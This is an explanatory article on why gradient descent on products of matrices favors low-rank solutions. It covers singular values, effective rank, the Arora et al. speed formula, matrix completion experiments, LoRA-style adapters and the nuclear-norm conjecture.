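# Low-rank bias in deep linear factorizations and its use in fine-tuning adapters

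## What are a deep linear factorization, its rank and a low-rank adapter?

A deep linear factorization writes a matrix as a product of trainable matrices, $W = W_L \cdots W_2 W_1$, with no other operation between them. When many matrices would fit the data equally well, training such a product by gradient descent, the standard method for neural networks, tends to produce a matrix of low rank, roughly one with few independent patterns. This happens even though no term in the objective favors low rank. Researchers call this tendency the low-rank bias, and it grows stronger with the number of factors.

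Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) developed a theory of the effect for products of any length in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*. In *Compressible Dynamics in Deep Overparameterized Low-Rank Learning & Adaptation*, Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved that, in a simplified training problem, each factor learns only within a small fixed set of directions. They used this result to design an adapter, a small trainable add-on for a pretrained language model. Practical networks are not linear, so it is reasonable to doubt whether these results apply to them. Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models* that the mathematical theory of emergent low rank is almost entirely limited to linear networks, though measurements find similar structure in nonlinear ones.

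### Singular values and rank

Multiplying a vector by a matrix stretches it and turns it. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which takes one input direction, multiplies it by a strength and sends it to one output direction. The strengths are the singular values. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} \;=\; 3\cdot\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} \;+\; 1\cdot\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

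This matrix triples the vector (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, here two. Removing the piece with singular value 1 leaves a matrix whose entries are all 1.5. Its two rows are identical, so its rank is one.

It is also the best rank-one approximation of the original. A theorem that Balzano and colleagues trace to Schmidt in 1907 and to Eckart and Young in 1936 states that keeping the $r$ largest pieces gives the closest matrix of rank $r$, and that the squared error equals the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values. In the example, the discarded singular value is 1, so the squared error should be 1² = 1. Four entries are each off by a half, which gives the same total, 4 × (1/2)² = 1.

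A low-rank matrix has few free parameters. If it is $d$-by-$d$ with rank $r$, it has $r(2d-r)$ of them, so a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 has 10,000 entries but only 975 free parameters. Someone who knew the rank was 5 could hope to reconstruct the whole matrix from a modest sample of its entries.

Exact rank is a poor measure of a trained matrix, because training rarely drives a singular value all the way to zero. A matrix with singular values 3 and 0.01 has rank two, just like one with 3 and 3. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a smooth substitute. Divide each singular value by their sum, which gives proportions $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, and take

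$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big).$$

The expression in the exponent is the entropy of the proportions, which measures how evenly they are spread. The result lies between 1 and the true rank, and equals the true rank only when all the nonzero singular values are equal. Singular values of 3 and 3 give exactly 2, values of 3 and 1 give 1.75, and values of 3 and 0.01 give 1.02.

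Numerical rank is a cruder measure that counts the singular values above a stated threshold. Yaras and colleagues count a singular value if it exceeds both $10^{-8}$ and $d$ times the largest singular value times the machine epsilon, which is the relative spacing of numbers in the computer's arithmetic. For a 768-by-768 matrix in 32-bit arithmetic, the second condition puts the threshold at about a ten-thousandth of the largest singular value. Singular values of 3 and 0.01 both easily exceed this threshold, so they give a numerical rank of two but an effective rank barely above one. A claim that a matrix is "low-rank" therefore means little until one knows the measure. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) lists "numerical rank" as another name for the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. Here it always means the count above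 a threshold.

### Implicit regularization in one equation

Gradient descent starts from initial parameters, computes the direction in which the loss (how badly the model fits the data) rises fastest, takes a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Theorists often study the limit of infinitely small steps, called gradient flow, because the path is then a smooth curve described by a differential equation.

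When a model has more parameters than it needs to fit the data, it is overparameterized, and usually infinitely many settings fit perfectly. Which of them does training reach? The smallest case has two parameters and one data point: find $w_1$ and $w_2$ with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$. The pairs (5, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 2.5) all work, as does every other point on that line. Take half the squared error as the loss,

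$$\ell(w_1,w_2) = \tfrac12\,(w_1 + 2w_2 - 5)^2,$$

whose gradient is the current error $w_1 + 2w_2 - 5$ times the vector (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step leads to (0.5, 1), the second to (0.75, 1.5) and the third to (0.875, 1.75). Every step is a multiple of (1, 2), so the parameters never leave the line through the origin in that direction, and that line meets the solutions at exactly one point, (1, 2). This happens to be the solution closest to the origin. Its length is about 2.24, while (0, 2.5) has length 2.5 and (5, 0) has length 5.

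The loss had no penalty on length. Adding one would have been explicit regularization, whereas a preference among equally good fits that comes from the training procedure itself is called implicit regularization. Balzano and colleagues give the general form for linear regression. Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the inputs and let $y$ hold the targets. If the inputs are linearly independent and there are fewer of them than parameters, gradient descent from zero converges to $X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y$, the shortest exact solution.

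The preference depends on the starting point. From (2, −1), the same procedure ends at (3, 1), which is far from the shortest solution. "Implicit regularization" also doesn't mean that the solution is a good one. Arora and colleagues distinguish which solution training reaches, which can be determined without test data, from whether that solution predicts well.

### What changes when the matrix is a product

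Each layer of an ordinary neural network multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry of the result. Without the nonlinear function, the network is a deep linear factorization, also known as a deep linear network or deep matrix factorization. The weight matrices $W_1$ to $W_L$ are its factors, their number $L$ is the depth, and their product $W$ is the product matrix. The width is the inner dimension, which is the size of the output that one factor passes to the next.

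If a $d$-by-$d$ matrix is the product of a $d$-by-$r$ and an $r$-by-$d$ matrix, its rank cannot exceed the width $r$. At full width, where every factor is $d$-by-$d$, the factorization does not limit the rank. The extra factors also add no expressive power, because a single matrix $W$ can represent the same map as any product of $d$-by-$d$ factors, and any $W$ can be written as such a product, for example $W$ times the identity times the identity.

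Factoring a matrix can change the result of training. Suppose the two numbers from the last example are the diagonal entries of a 2-by-2 matrix, and so its singular values, and the single data point is still $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$. Training the matrix directly, with both diagonal entries starting at 0.01, again gives a result very near (1, 2). If the matrix is instead written as a product of two factors, each with diagonal entries starting at 0.1, the starting matrix and loss are the same, but gradient descent with very small steps ends at about (0.16, 2.42). This result has an effective rank of 1.26, compared with 1.89 for direct training. If the factors' diagonal entries start at 0.01, the result is about (0.02, 2.49), which is close to a matrix of rank one.

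This happens because, by the chain rule, the gradient for one factor contains the other factor, so an entry that is already larger grows faster. The data contribute twice as much to the second entry's gradient, so the gap between it and the first entry widens until the error reaches zero.

*Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization* (2026) notes that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) as a function of the product but nonconvex as a function of the factors. For example, if the factors are single numbers and the target is $w_2 w_1 = 1$, then (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit exactly, but their midpoint (0, 0) does not. The same paper calls overparameterized factorization a standard proxy for deep models because it isolates how redundant parameters affect the path of training and is still simple enough to analyze.

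### Matrix completion as the test problem

To see whether a bias towards low rank is any use, one needs a task in which the right answer has low rank and the data leave room for wrong ones. Matrix completion is such a task. Someone hides most entries of a matrix, and the solver must fill them in. Suppose that the visible part is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&?\end{pmatrix}.$$

Any number is consistent with the visible entries, but only 4 gives a matrix of rank one. Recommendation data also form a table with missing entries. The MovieLens 100K dataset, which Arora and colleagues use in one experiment, has 100,000 ratings in a table of 943 users and 1,682 films, so about 6% of the cells are filled.

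Formally, let $\Phi$ be the unknown target matrix, of true rank $r^*$, and let $\Omega$ be a mask with a 1 for every visible entry and a 0 for every hidden one. Training minimizes

$$\tfrac12\,\big\|\,\Omega \odot (W_L\cdots W_1 - \Phi)\,\big\|_F^2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and the squared norm adds up the squares of all entries. The visible entries are the training set. The hidden ones are the test set, and the error on them measures generalization. If nothing is hidden, the mask drops out and the task becomes plain matrix factorization, in which the only question is how training gets to $\Phi$. That easier version is the one for which the strongest proofs exist.

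Arora and colleagues tried factorizations of depths 2, 3 and 4 on random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10, at full width and with initial weights of typical size 0.001. A three-factor model has 30,000 parameters, while a rank-5 target has 975 free numbers, so the model could fit the visible entries and still get the hidden ones wrong. Depths 3 and 4 recovered the hidden entries much more accurately than depth 2 when few entries were visible, and every depth did well when many were. A method biased towards low rank should do well in this experiment because the targets were chosen to be low-rank. Whether the tasks people care about are also low-rank is an empirical question.

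### Fine-tuning and LoRA

A pretrained language model has been trained on a large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. The simplest form updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory and produces a complete new copy of the model for each task.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this cost. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that the change a weight matrix undergoes during fine-tuning has low rank, even when the matrix itself does not. They freeze the pretrained matrix $W_0$ and train only an added update, the adapter $\Delta W$. For an input $x$ the layer computes

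$$W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx,$$

where $B$ is $d$-by-$r$, $A$ is $r$-by-$d$, and the user picks a rank $r$ far below $d$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the update, and dividing by $r$ reduces the need to retune other settings when $r$ changes. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ starts at zero, so the update is zero at first and fine-tuning begins from exactly the pretrained model. Starting both at zero would fail, for a reason already met: the gradient of each factor contains the other, and neither would ever move. After training, the user can add $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ into $W_0$ once and for all, and the finished model then runs as fast as the original.

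A typical attention matrix in the base version of BERT, an early Google language model that is small by today's standards, is 768 by 768 and has 589,824 entries. An adapter with $r = 8$ has 2 × 768 × 8 = 12,288 parameters, one forty-eighth as many. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file they had to store per task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using $r = 4$ on two of the matrices in each layer. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) describes LoRA as the de facto standard for fine-tuning with few parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) does too, and lists the main alternatives as niche, rarely used or obsolete.

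### Imposing a rank or finding one

$BA$ is a linear factorization of depth two and width $r$. Li and colleagues point out that classical low-rank recovery problems amount to LoRA applied to a single linear layer. In LoRA, unlike in the full-width products above, the user imposes the low rank by choosing $r$. The rank of $BA$ cannot exceed $r$, even if a higher rank would fit the data better.

This makes $r$ hard to choose. If it is too small, the adapter cannot represent what the task requires, but a larger $r$ may lead to overfitting, especially when there are few training examples. Different matrices in the model may also need different ranks. Yaras and colleagues adapted 72 matrices in BERT, and it would be impractical to try several ranks for each one separately.

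*Structural Correspondence and Universal Approximation in Diagonal plus Low-Rank Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts networks that arrive at a low-rank solution, which can use every direction during training, with networks of fixed low rank, which lose most directions from the outset. This objection to a fixed low rank is weaker for LoRA than for networks whose weights are low-rank throughout, because LoRA confines only the update and the frozen $W_0$ still acts in all directions. The restriction still limits what fine-tuning can learn, since only the update is trained.

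A product of three full-width factors would remove the restriction on rank. For a 768-by-768 matrix, it has 1,769,472 parameters, three times as many as the matrix it adjusts. That seems odd for a method meant to reduce the number of trained parameters, but gradient descent might lower the rank by itself, to a different level in each matrix. Deep LoRA, the adapter that Yaras and colleagues propose, starts from this possibility. The questions are whether this happens inside a real language model and whether the rank that training reaches is better for the task than one the user would have picked.

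## Why does gradient descent on a product of matrices favor low rank?

When a matrix is a product of factors, gradient descent changes its large singular values faster than its small ones, and each added factor widens the difference. If all the singular values start near zero, the few that grow first can fit the data while the rest are still small. Arora and colleagues derived an exact formula for how this speed depends on size in 2019.

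Factors that are single numbers show where the formula comes from. Suppose that each of $L$ factors equals $a$, so that the product is $\sigma = a^L$, and let $g$ be the slope of the loss with respect to the product. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to one factor is $g$ times the other $L-1$ factors, so under gradient flow each factor changes at the rate $-a^{L-1}g$. Moving one factor moves the product $a^{L-1}$ times as much, and there are $L$ factors. Together this gives

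$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = -L\,a^{2(L-1)}\,g = -L\,\sigma^{2-2/L}\,g.$$

The other factors scale both the gradient that reaches a given factor and the effect of that factor's movement on the product. With one factor, the exponent of $\sigma$ is zero, so the speed depends only on $g$. With two factors, the speed is proportional to $\sigma$. The hard part is to show that every singular value of a matrix product follows the same equation, even though the singular directions turn during training.

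### What the theory assumes

The theory covers gradient flow on any loss that is an analytic function of the product matrix, meaning a function that equals its Taylor series near every point. Examples include the squared error on the observed entries of a matrix and many losses that don't involve a low-rank target.

The remaining assumption concerns the start. The factors must be balanced, which means that

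$$W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1} = W_l W_l^\top$$

for every pair of neighbors. For single numbers, this requires only that they have the same absolute size. For matrices, it requires neighboring factors to have the same singular values, and the output directions of each factor to match the input directions of the next.

Training preserves balance. Write $G$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the product matrix. Under gradient flow, the factor $W_l$ changes at the rate

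$$\frac{dW_l}{dt} = -\,(W_L\cdots W_{l+1})^\top\, G\,(W_{l-1}\cdots W_1)^\top .$$

Multiply this equation by $W_l^\top$ on the right, and multiply the equation for the next factor by $W_{l+1}^\top$ on the left. The two right-hand sides are now identical, so

$$W_{l+1}^\top\,\frac{dW_{l+1}}{dt} = \frac{dW_l}{dt}\,W_l^\top .$$

Adding each side to its own transpose turns the left side into the time derivative of $W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}$ and the right side into that of $W_l W_l^\top$. The difference $W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1} - W_l W_l^\top$ is therefore constant, so it stays zero if it starts at zero.

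Nobody balances random factors by hand, so theorists usually justify the assumption by saying that a start near zero is approximately balanced. This is true only in absolute terms. For two 100-by-100 factors whose entries are random with standard deviation 0.001, the difference between $W_2^\top W_2$ and $W_1W_1^\top$ has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of about 0.0014. Each of those two matrices also has a norm of about 0.0014, so the factors are not balanced relative to their own size. The assumption becomes accurate as the factors grow, because the difference stays at 0.0014. By the time their product reaches a typical random target of rank 5, each of the two matrices has a norm of about 220, and the imbalance is less than one part in 100,000. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (Cohen and Razin, 2024) makes the general point that the imbalance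 shrinks relative to the weights as training moves away from the origin. The formula is therefore least reliable at the very start of training.

The equations of Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, imply that weight decay also helps by shrinking any imbalance between layers exponentially. To check whether the idealized theory describes ordinary gradient descent, they trained linear networks of depth two and three in the usual way on a regression dataset of gas-sensor readings, with 2,565 examples and 128 features. They then trained a single-layer model with the update rule that the theory predicts for the product, and the loss curves closely matched.

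### From the factors to the product matrix

Balance makes the product easy to handle. If the factors are square, one can write each of them as $W_l = Q_l\,S\,Q_{l-1}^\top$, where every $Q$ is a rotation or reflection and $S$ is a diagonal matrix of singular values that all the factors share. In the product, each inner $Q$ meets its own transpose and cancels, which leaves

$$W = Q_L\,S^L\,Q_0^\top .$$

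Each singular value $\sigma$ of the product is therefore the $L$-th power of a singular value $\sigma^{1/L}$ shared by every factor, as with single numbers.

The product changes because each factor changes, so its rate of change is a sum of $L$ terms. In the term for $W_l$, the factors to the left of $W_l$ appear once from the product rule and once from the gradient. They combine into $Q_L S^{2(L-l)} Q_L^\top$, which is a fractional power of $WW^\top$. The factors to the right combine in the same way, and the result is

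$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -\sum_{l=1}^{L}\,(WW^\top)^{\frac{L-l}{L}}\;G\;(W^\top W)^{\frac{l-1}{L}} .$$

Raising a matrix to a fractional power leaves its eigenvectors unchanged and raises each eigenvalue to that power. At depth one, both powers are zero, so the equation reduces to ordinary gradient flow on $W$.

Arora, Cohen and Hazan derived this equation a year before the work on low rank, while asking whether extra layers could speed up training. They read it as gradient descent on a single matrix with a filter applied to the gradient. The part of the gradient that connects input direction $v_s$ to output direction $u_r$ gets multiplied by

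$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sigma_r^{2(L-l)/L}\,\sigma_s^{2(l-1)/L},$$

which is large when the current matrix already acts strongly in those directions. Since training starts near zero, the current matrix is roughly the sum of all movement so far. The filter therefore favors directions in which the matrix has already moved. The width of the factors appears nowhere in the equation, only their number.

### The speed of a singular value

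Let $u_r$ and $v_r$ be the output and input directions that belong to the singular value $\sigma_r$. Both have length one, so they can turn but not stretch, and turning a unit vector slightly moves it at right angles to itself. This movement contributes nothing to $u_r^\top \frac{dW}{dt} v_r$, which is therefore exactly the rate of change of $\sigma_r$. Now insert the equation for the product matrix. In the $l$-th term, the left power contributes $\sigma_r^{2(L-l)/L}$ and the right power contributes $\sigma_r^{2(l-1)/L}$. The exponents add up to $2-2/L$ whatever $l$ is, so all $L$ terms are equal:

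$$\frac{d\sigma_r}{dt} = -L\,\sigma_r^{\,2-2/L}\,\big\langle \nabla \ell(W),\,u_r v_r^\top\big\rangle .$$

The angle brackets stand for $u_r^\top G\,v_r$, the rate at which the loss would rise if $\sigma_r$ grew. Its negative is the pull that the data exert on that singular value. Depth affects the speed only through the multiplier $L\,\sigma^{2-2/L}$ in front of the pull:

| Depth | Multiplier | at σ = 0.001 | at σ = 0.1 | at σ = 1 | at σ = 10 |
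|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2σ | 0.002 | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 3σ^(4/3) | 0.0003 | 0.14 | 3 | 65 |
| 4 | 4σ^(3/2) | 0.00013 | 0.13 | 4 | 126 |

When the loss gradient is equally strong along both singular directions, a singular value of 1 changes a thousand times as fast as one of 0.001 at depth two, ten thousand times as fast at depth three, and over thirty thousand times as fast at depth four. Compared with depth two, depth three slows down singular values below about 0.3 and speeds up those above it.

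The multiplier applies to shrinking as well as growth, so a shrinking singular value slows down as it approaches zero and never reaches it. Arora and colleagues prove that at depth two or more, a singular value that starts positive stays positive, and one that starts at exactly zero stays at zero. A product that starts with full rank therefore keeps full rank throughout training, and only its effective rank can fall. Gradient descent produces this low effective rank by keeping unneeded singular values small rather than by removing them, which works only if they start small.

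Balance and a small start are thus separate requirements. If every factor starts as the identity matrix, the factors are perfectly balanced and the formula holds exactly, but every singular value starts at 1, so none has an advantage over the others. Arora, Cohen and Hazan recommend this kind of start because it speeds up training. From a near-zero start, their four-layer linear network made no visible progress for about 65,000 steps, and an eight-layer one seemed stuck even after 100,000. Both began to improve immediately when started from the identity. The slow growth from a near-zero start, which practitioners know as the vanishing gradient problem, also produces the low-rank bias.

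### The singular directions

The pulls depend on how the product's singular directions lie relative to the gradient, and these directions turn during training. Arora and colleagues derive equations for this turning, which imply that if the product's singular directions stop moving, they must be aligned with the singular directions of the gradient.

If the singular directions of $W$ stay fixed, only its singular values change, so the movement of $W$ has no component that connects the input direction $v_s$ to a different output direction $u_r$. By the equation for the product matrix, this component equals $-u_r^\top G\,v_s$ times the sum of powers given above, which is positive as long as $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_s$ are. So $u_r^\top G\,v_s$ must be zero whenever $r \neq s$, which means that the gradient has the same singular directions as the product. The formal statement requires the singular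 values to be distinct and nonzero at the start.

Earlier work had shown only that directions already aligned with the gradient stay fixed. The new result shows the converse, that directions can stay fixed only if they are aligned with the gradient. It does not prove that the directions stop moving or give a time by which they do, so the paper relies on measurements for this. In its depth-two runs, the diagonal entries of $U^\top G\,V$ were much larger on average than the off-diagonal entries for as long as the singular values were still changing. The directions had therefore aligned fairly well before most of the growth took place. Once they are aligned, each pull is, up to sign, a singular value of the gradient, and the matrix problem separates into scalar equations.

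### A worked example

Suppose that two singular values both start at 0.001 and that the data pull on one with strength 1 and on the other with strength 0.5, without change. For a constant pull $p$, the speed formula becomes $d\sigma/dt = L\,\sigma^{2-2/L}\,p$. Moving all the $\sigma$ terms to one side and integrating from the starting value gives

$$\int_{0.001}^{\sigma}\frac{ds}{s^{\,2-2/L}} = L\,p\,t .$$

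The integral has a simple form at each depth:

$$
\begin{aligned}
L=1:&\quad \sigma - 0.001 = p\,t\\
L=2:&\quad \ln(\sigma/0.001) = 2\,p\,t\\
L=3:&\quad 10-\sigma^{-1/3} = p\,t\\
L=4:&\quad 31.6-\sigma^{-1/2} = 2\,p\,t
\end{aligned}
$$

The values 10 and 31.6 are $0.001^{-1/3}$ and $0.001^{-1/2}$. At depth three, the stronger singular value reaches 1 when $10-t=1$, so $t=9$. At that time, the weaker one satisfies $\sigma^{-1/3} = 10-4.5 = 5.5$, so it is $5.5^{-3}$, or about 0.006. The calculation is similar for the other depths.

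| Depth | Time at which the stronger reaches 1 | Weaker value at that time | Effective rank of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.032 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 0.006 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 15.3 | 0.004 | 1.02 |

A two-to-one ratio between the pulls becomes about thirty to one at depth two and over a hundred and sixty to one at depth three. The second factor accounts for most of the reduction in the weaker value. The third still matters, but the fourth adds little. Even with infinitely many factors, the weaker value would be 0.002, because it cannot fall below its starting value.

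At depths above two, the weaker value also has an upper limit. At depth two, it keeps growing as the square root of the stronger one. However large the stronger value became, the weaker one would never pass 0.008 at depth three or 0.004 at depth four.

The initial size of the singular values matters as much as the depth. If both start at 0.5 instead of 0.001, then at depth three the weaker one is at 0.69 when the stronger reaches 1, close to the 0.75 it would have at depth one. A depth-two product can also match the 0.006 that depth three gives from a start of 0.001, if its own singular values start at about 0.00004.

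### What changes when the error shrinks

The error shrinks as the model fits the data, and the pull shrinks with it, so treating the pull as constant is a simplification. How much this matters depends on whether the singular values share one error or each have their own.

Arora and colleagues work through a case in which all the singular values share one error. The data consist of a single measurement, a weighted sum of the entries of $W$, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient is then the current error times a fixed matrix, so as the error shrinks, the growth of every singular value slows by the same factor. The times in the table would change, but the weaker singular values would not, provided that the singular directions line up with the fixed matrix from the start.

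The small problem $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ is of this kind. The error pulls twice as hard on $w_2$ as on $w_1$, so in a product of two factors the logarithm of $w_2$ grows twice as fast as that of $w_1$. Starting from 0.01, $w_1$ grows by a factor of 15.6 and $w_2$ by the square of 15.6 before the equation holds, which gives the end point (0.16, 2.42) that gradient descent reached. Adding a third factor, with the product again starting at 0.01, moves the end point to (0.05, 2.47). The low rank is permanent here because both weights share the same error, so $w_1$ stops growing once $w_2$ has fitted the measurement.

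When every entry of the target is visible, each singular value has its own error, so training eventually fits the smaller ones too. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1. If a product of two factors starts at 0.001 times the identity and is trained to match this matrix, its larger singular value reaches 2.95 by time 2, while the smaller one reaches only 0.05, so the product is nearly rank one. By time 5, the smaller one is also close to its target. In plain factorization, the bias therefore determines the order in which training finds the singular values, and it affects the final matrix only if training stops early. In matrix completion, the bias can determine the final matrix, because several matrices fit the visible entries.

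These special cases do not prove a general theorem about where training ends. The speed formula is exact at every moment, but the pulls change over time in ways that depend on the data. Cohen and Razin describe the process as greedy, because singular values rise one after another and training in effect searches among matrices of rank one, then rank two, and so on. They add that the final matrix provably has low rank under certain conditions. The general claim is that gradient flow from a small multiple of the identity favors low rank at every depth of two or more. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) still presents this claim as an expectation based on the simpler case of vectors. Whether the preference amounts to minimizing some norm of the matrix is a separate question.

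### An earlier solution for a special start

The catching-up example uses a formula that is older than the general theory. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied linear networks trained with squared error on inputs that have equal variance in every direction and no correlations. The task then reduces to factorizing a known, fully visible matrix. For a singular value $s$ of the target and the matching singular value $\sigma$ of the product, they obtained

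$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = L\,\sigma^{2-2/L}\,(s-\sigma),$$

up to a constant that sets the unit of time. This is the speed formula with $s-\sigma$ as the pull. For depth two they solved it completely. The solution is an S-shaped curve with a long plateau, a sudden rise and a leveling off, and the time it takes is roughly proportional to $1/s$, so training finds the strong patterns in the data first. They also found the conserved quantity behind balance, in the form $a^2-b^2$ for two scalar factors.

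Their exact solutions require a start in which the singular directions of neighboring factors match and the outermost directions match those of the target. The singular directions then stay fixed, and each singular value evolves independently. From any other start, the patterns interfere with one another, and they found the equations hard to solve exactly. In their simulations, the curves from small random starts came close to the exact solutions.

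Arora and colleagues removed the need to know the target's directions in advance. Their analysis assumes a balanced initialization, but the directions can point anywhere and turn during training. The loss also need not be squared error on a fully observed matrix. The theory therefore applies to matrix completion, where the target's directions are unknown.

The two papers also use the same equation to study different questions. Saxe and colleagues studied how long deep networks take to learn, and concluded that with the right initialization, extra depth adds only a limited delay. The 2019 paper examines which of many possible solutions training reaches.

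### Where depth helped in experiments

Matrix completion shows why a factorization is needed. If gradient descent trains the matrix directly, the loss does not depend on the hidden entries, so their gradient is zero and they keep their starting values. Starting from zero, the visible entries 1, 2 and 2 of a two-by-two matrix would end up correct, but the hidden one would remain 0. In a product, every entry depends on parameters that it shares with other entries, so fitting the visible entries also changes the hidden ones. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) likewise reports that recovery at depth one requires an explicit penalty, while a small initialization is enough at depth two or more.

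Arora and colleagues tested matrix completion at depths two, three and four, varying the number of visible entries in steps of 250. They ran gradient descent on all visible entries at once, with a learning rate of 0.001 and no penalty, until the training loss fell below one millionth or a million steps had passed. They ran each setting three times from different random starts, and the results hardly varied between runs.

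Depths three and four did better than depth two only when few entries were visible, and in those cases their solutions also had a lower effective rank. Depth four was indistinguishable from depth three throughout. This fits the worked example, where most of the gain comes from the second and third factors.

The comparison does not isolate depth completely. The initial weights had the same typical size, 0.001, at every depth, and multiplying more small matrices gives a smaller product. The entries of the starting product were around 0.00001 at depth two and 0.0000001 at depth three. A smaller start strengthens the bias by itself, so it could explain part of depth three's advantage. Further runs tested this to some extent, with the initial weights divided by two and by four. Depth three did not change noticeably, but depth two moved further towards low rank. The depth-two weights would have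 had to be divided by ten to match depth three's original starting product. The paper acknowledges that depth two might eventually match the deeper factorizations, but only from starts far smaller than is customary. In practice, then, depth gives a strong bias without an extremely small start.

Experiments at depths one, two and three tracked the product matrix's ten largest singular values during training. One run used a rank-5 matrix with 2,000 of its 10,000 entries observed. At depths two and three, the singular values grew slowly near zero and then rose quickly, and the change from slow to fast was sharper at depth three.

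They repeated this on the MovieLens 100K film ratings, training on only 10,000 randomly chosen ratings, about 0.6% of the cells in the table, to save computing time. Again, more depth led to a few large singular values and many small ones. Nobody had constructed this table to have low rank, so the run is good evidence that the bias also appears on real data. But the paper reports only the singular values and not the error on the hidden ratings, so we can't tell from this run whether the extra depth improved the predictions.

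*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) finds the same effect of depth in classification, using a simplified model in which the features that enter the final layers are free parameters. In one structured setting with 16 classes, the effective rank of the matrix of average class scores, averaged over ten runs, fell steadily as the number of layers grew. In other runs, the network often reached a low-rank solution even though a different solution separated the classes by a wider margin.

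## Is the low-rank bias a hidden penalty on some matrix norm?

For some problems, the bias is a hidden penalty on the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. When the measurements have a special structure, gradient descent on a product of matrices, starting from very small values, ends at the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm. In other problems, including matrix completion with few observed entries, it ends at a matrix with a larger nuclear norm but a lower effective rank than the minimum-nuclear-norm fit, and no other norm accounts for all the evidence.

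The idea of a hidden norm comes from linear regression, where gradient descent from zero finds the exact solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. If training a product of matrices also minimized some norm, theorists could study an ordinary optimization problem instead of the path of training. The nuclear norm was the obvious candidate, because it is convex and minimizing it provably recovers a low-rank matrix from enough measurements.

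### The nuclear norm conjecture

In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017), Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues trained products of the form $UU^\top$ to match measurements of a 50-by-50 matrix, each a weighted sum of its entries. With 300 random measurements of a rank-2 matrix, full-width factors and a small initialization, gradient descent recovered the matrix well, and the nuclear norm of the result was close to the smallest possible. The norm stayed low even with 25 measurements, far too few for recovery. The researchers conjectured that as the initialization and step size shrink to zero, training converges to the fit with the smallest nuclear norm.

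They proved this for measurements that commute, meaning that the matrices of weights satisfy $A_iA_j = A_jA_i$. Such matrices share their eigenvectors, so from a start at a small multiple of the identity, only the singular values change. At depth two, the pull on a singular value sets the growth rate of its logarithm. If every singular value starts at $\alpha$, then at any later time

$$\sigma_k = \alpha\,\exp\Big(\sum_i s_i\,a_{ik}\Big),$$

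where $a_{ik}$ is the weight of $\sigma_k$ in measurement $i$ and $s_i$ is proportional to the error in that measurement, added up over training. As $\alpha$ shrinks, a singular value that ends at a fixed positive size needs an exponent close to $\log(1/\alpha)$, and the exponents of the others cannot be larger. Dividing each $s_i$ by $\log(1/\alpha)$ therefore gives, in the limit, numbers $\nu_i$ for which $\sum_i \nu_i a_{ik}$ equals 1 if $\sigma_k$ is positive and is at most 1 otherwise. Any other fit $\sigma'$ without negative values then satisfies

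$$\sum_k \sigma'_k \;\ge\; \sum_k\sum_i \nu_i\,a_{ik}\,\sigma'_k \;=\; \sum_i \nu_i\,y_i \;=\; \sum_k \sigma_k ,$$

where $y_i$ is the value of measurement $i$. No fit has a smaller sum. In the small problem $w_1+2w_2=5$, this gives (0, 2.5), the point that training approaches as the start shrinks.

The proof does not cover most matrix completion problems, because measurements of two entries in the same row do not commute. Gunasekar and colleagues expected the conjecture to hold anyway. They tested all 15 valid patterns of four observations in a symmetric 3-by-3 matrix, with up to 10,000 combinations of values for each, and small initializations almost always led to a nearly minimal nuclear norm.

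In some of their larger experiments, gradient descent did not reach the minimum nuclear norm, which they thought might be due to numerical error or a starting point that was not small enough. On the MovieLens film ratings, it reached a nuclear norm of 8,876, while the minimum was 8,391. But its test error was lower, at 0.263 against 0.288 for the minimum-norm solution.

### Why deeper products cast doubt on it

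Arora and colleagues extended the proof to every depth. If the measurements commute and training starts at a small multiple of the identity, a product of three or more factors also ends at the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. The argument is much the same, with a negative power of $\alpha$ in place of $\log(1/\alpha)$.

This was awkward because their experiments showed a stronger low-rank bias at depth three than at depth two. One might have expected each depth to have its own penalty, such as the sum $\sum_k \sigma_k^p$ with $p$ falling as depth grows. For $p$ below 1, this sum is a power of a Schatten quasi-norm, which isn't a norm because it violates the triangle inequality. As $p$ approaches zero, the sum approaches the rank.

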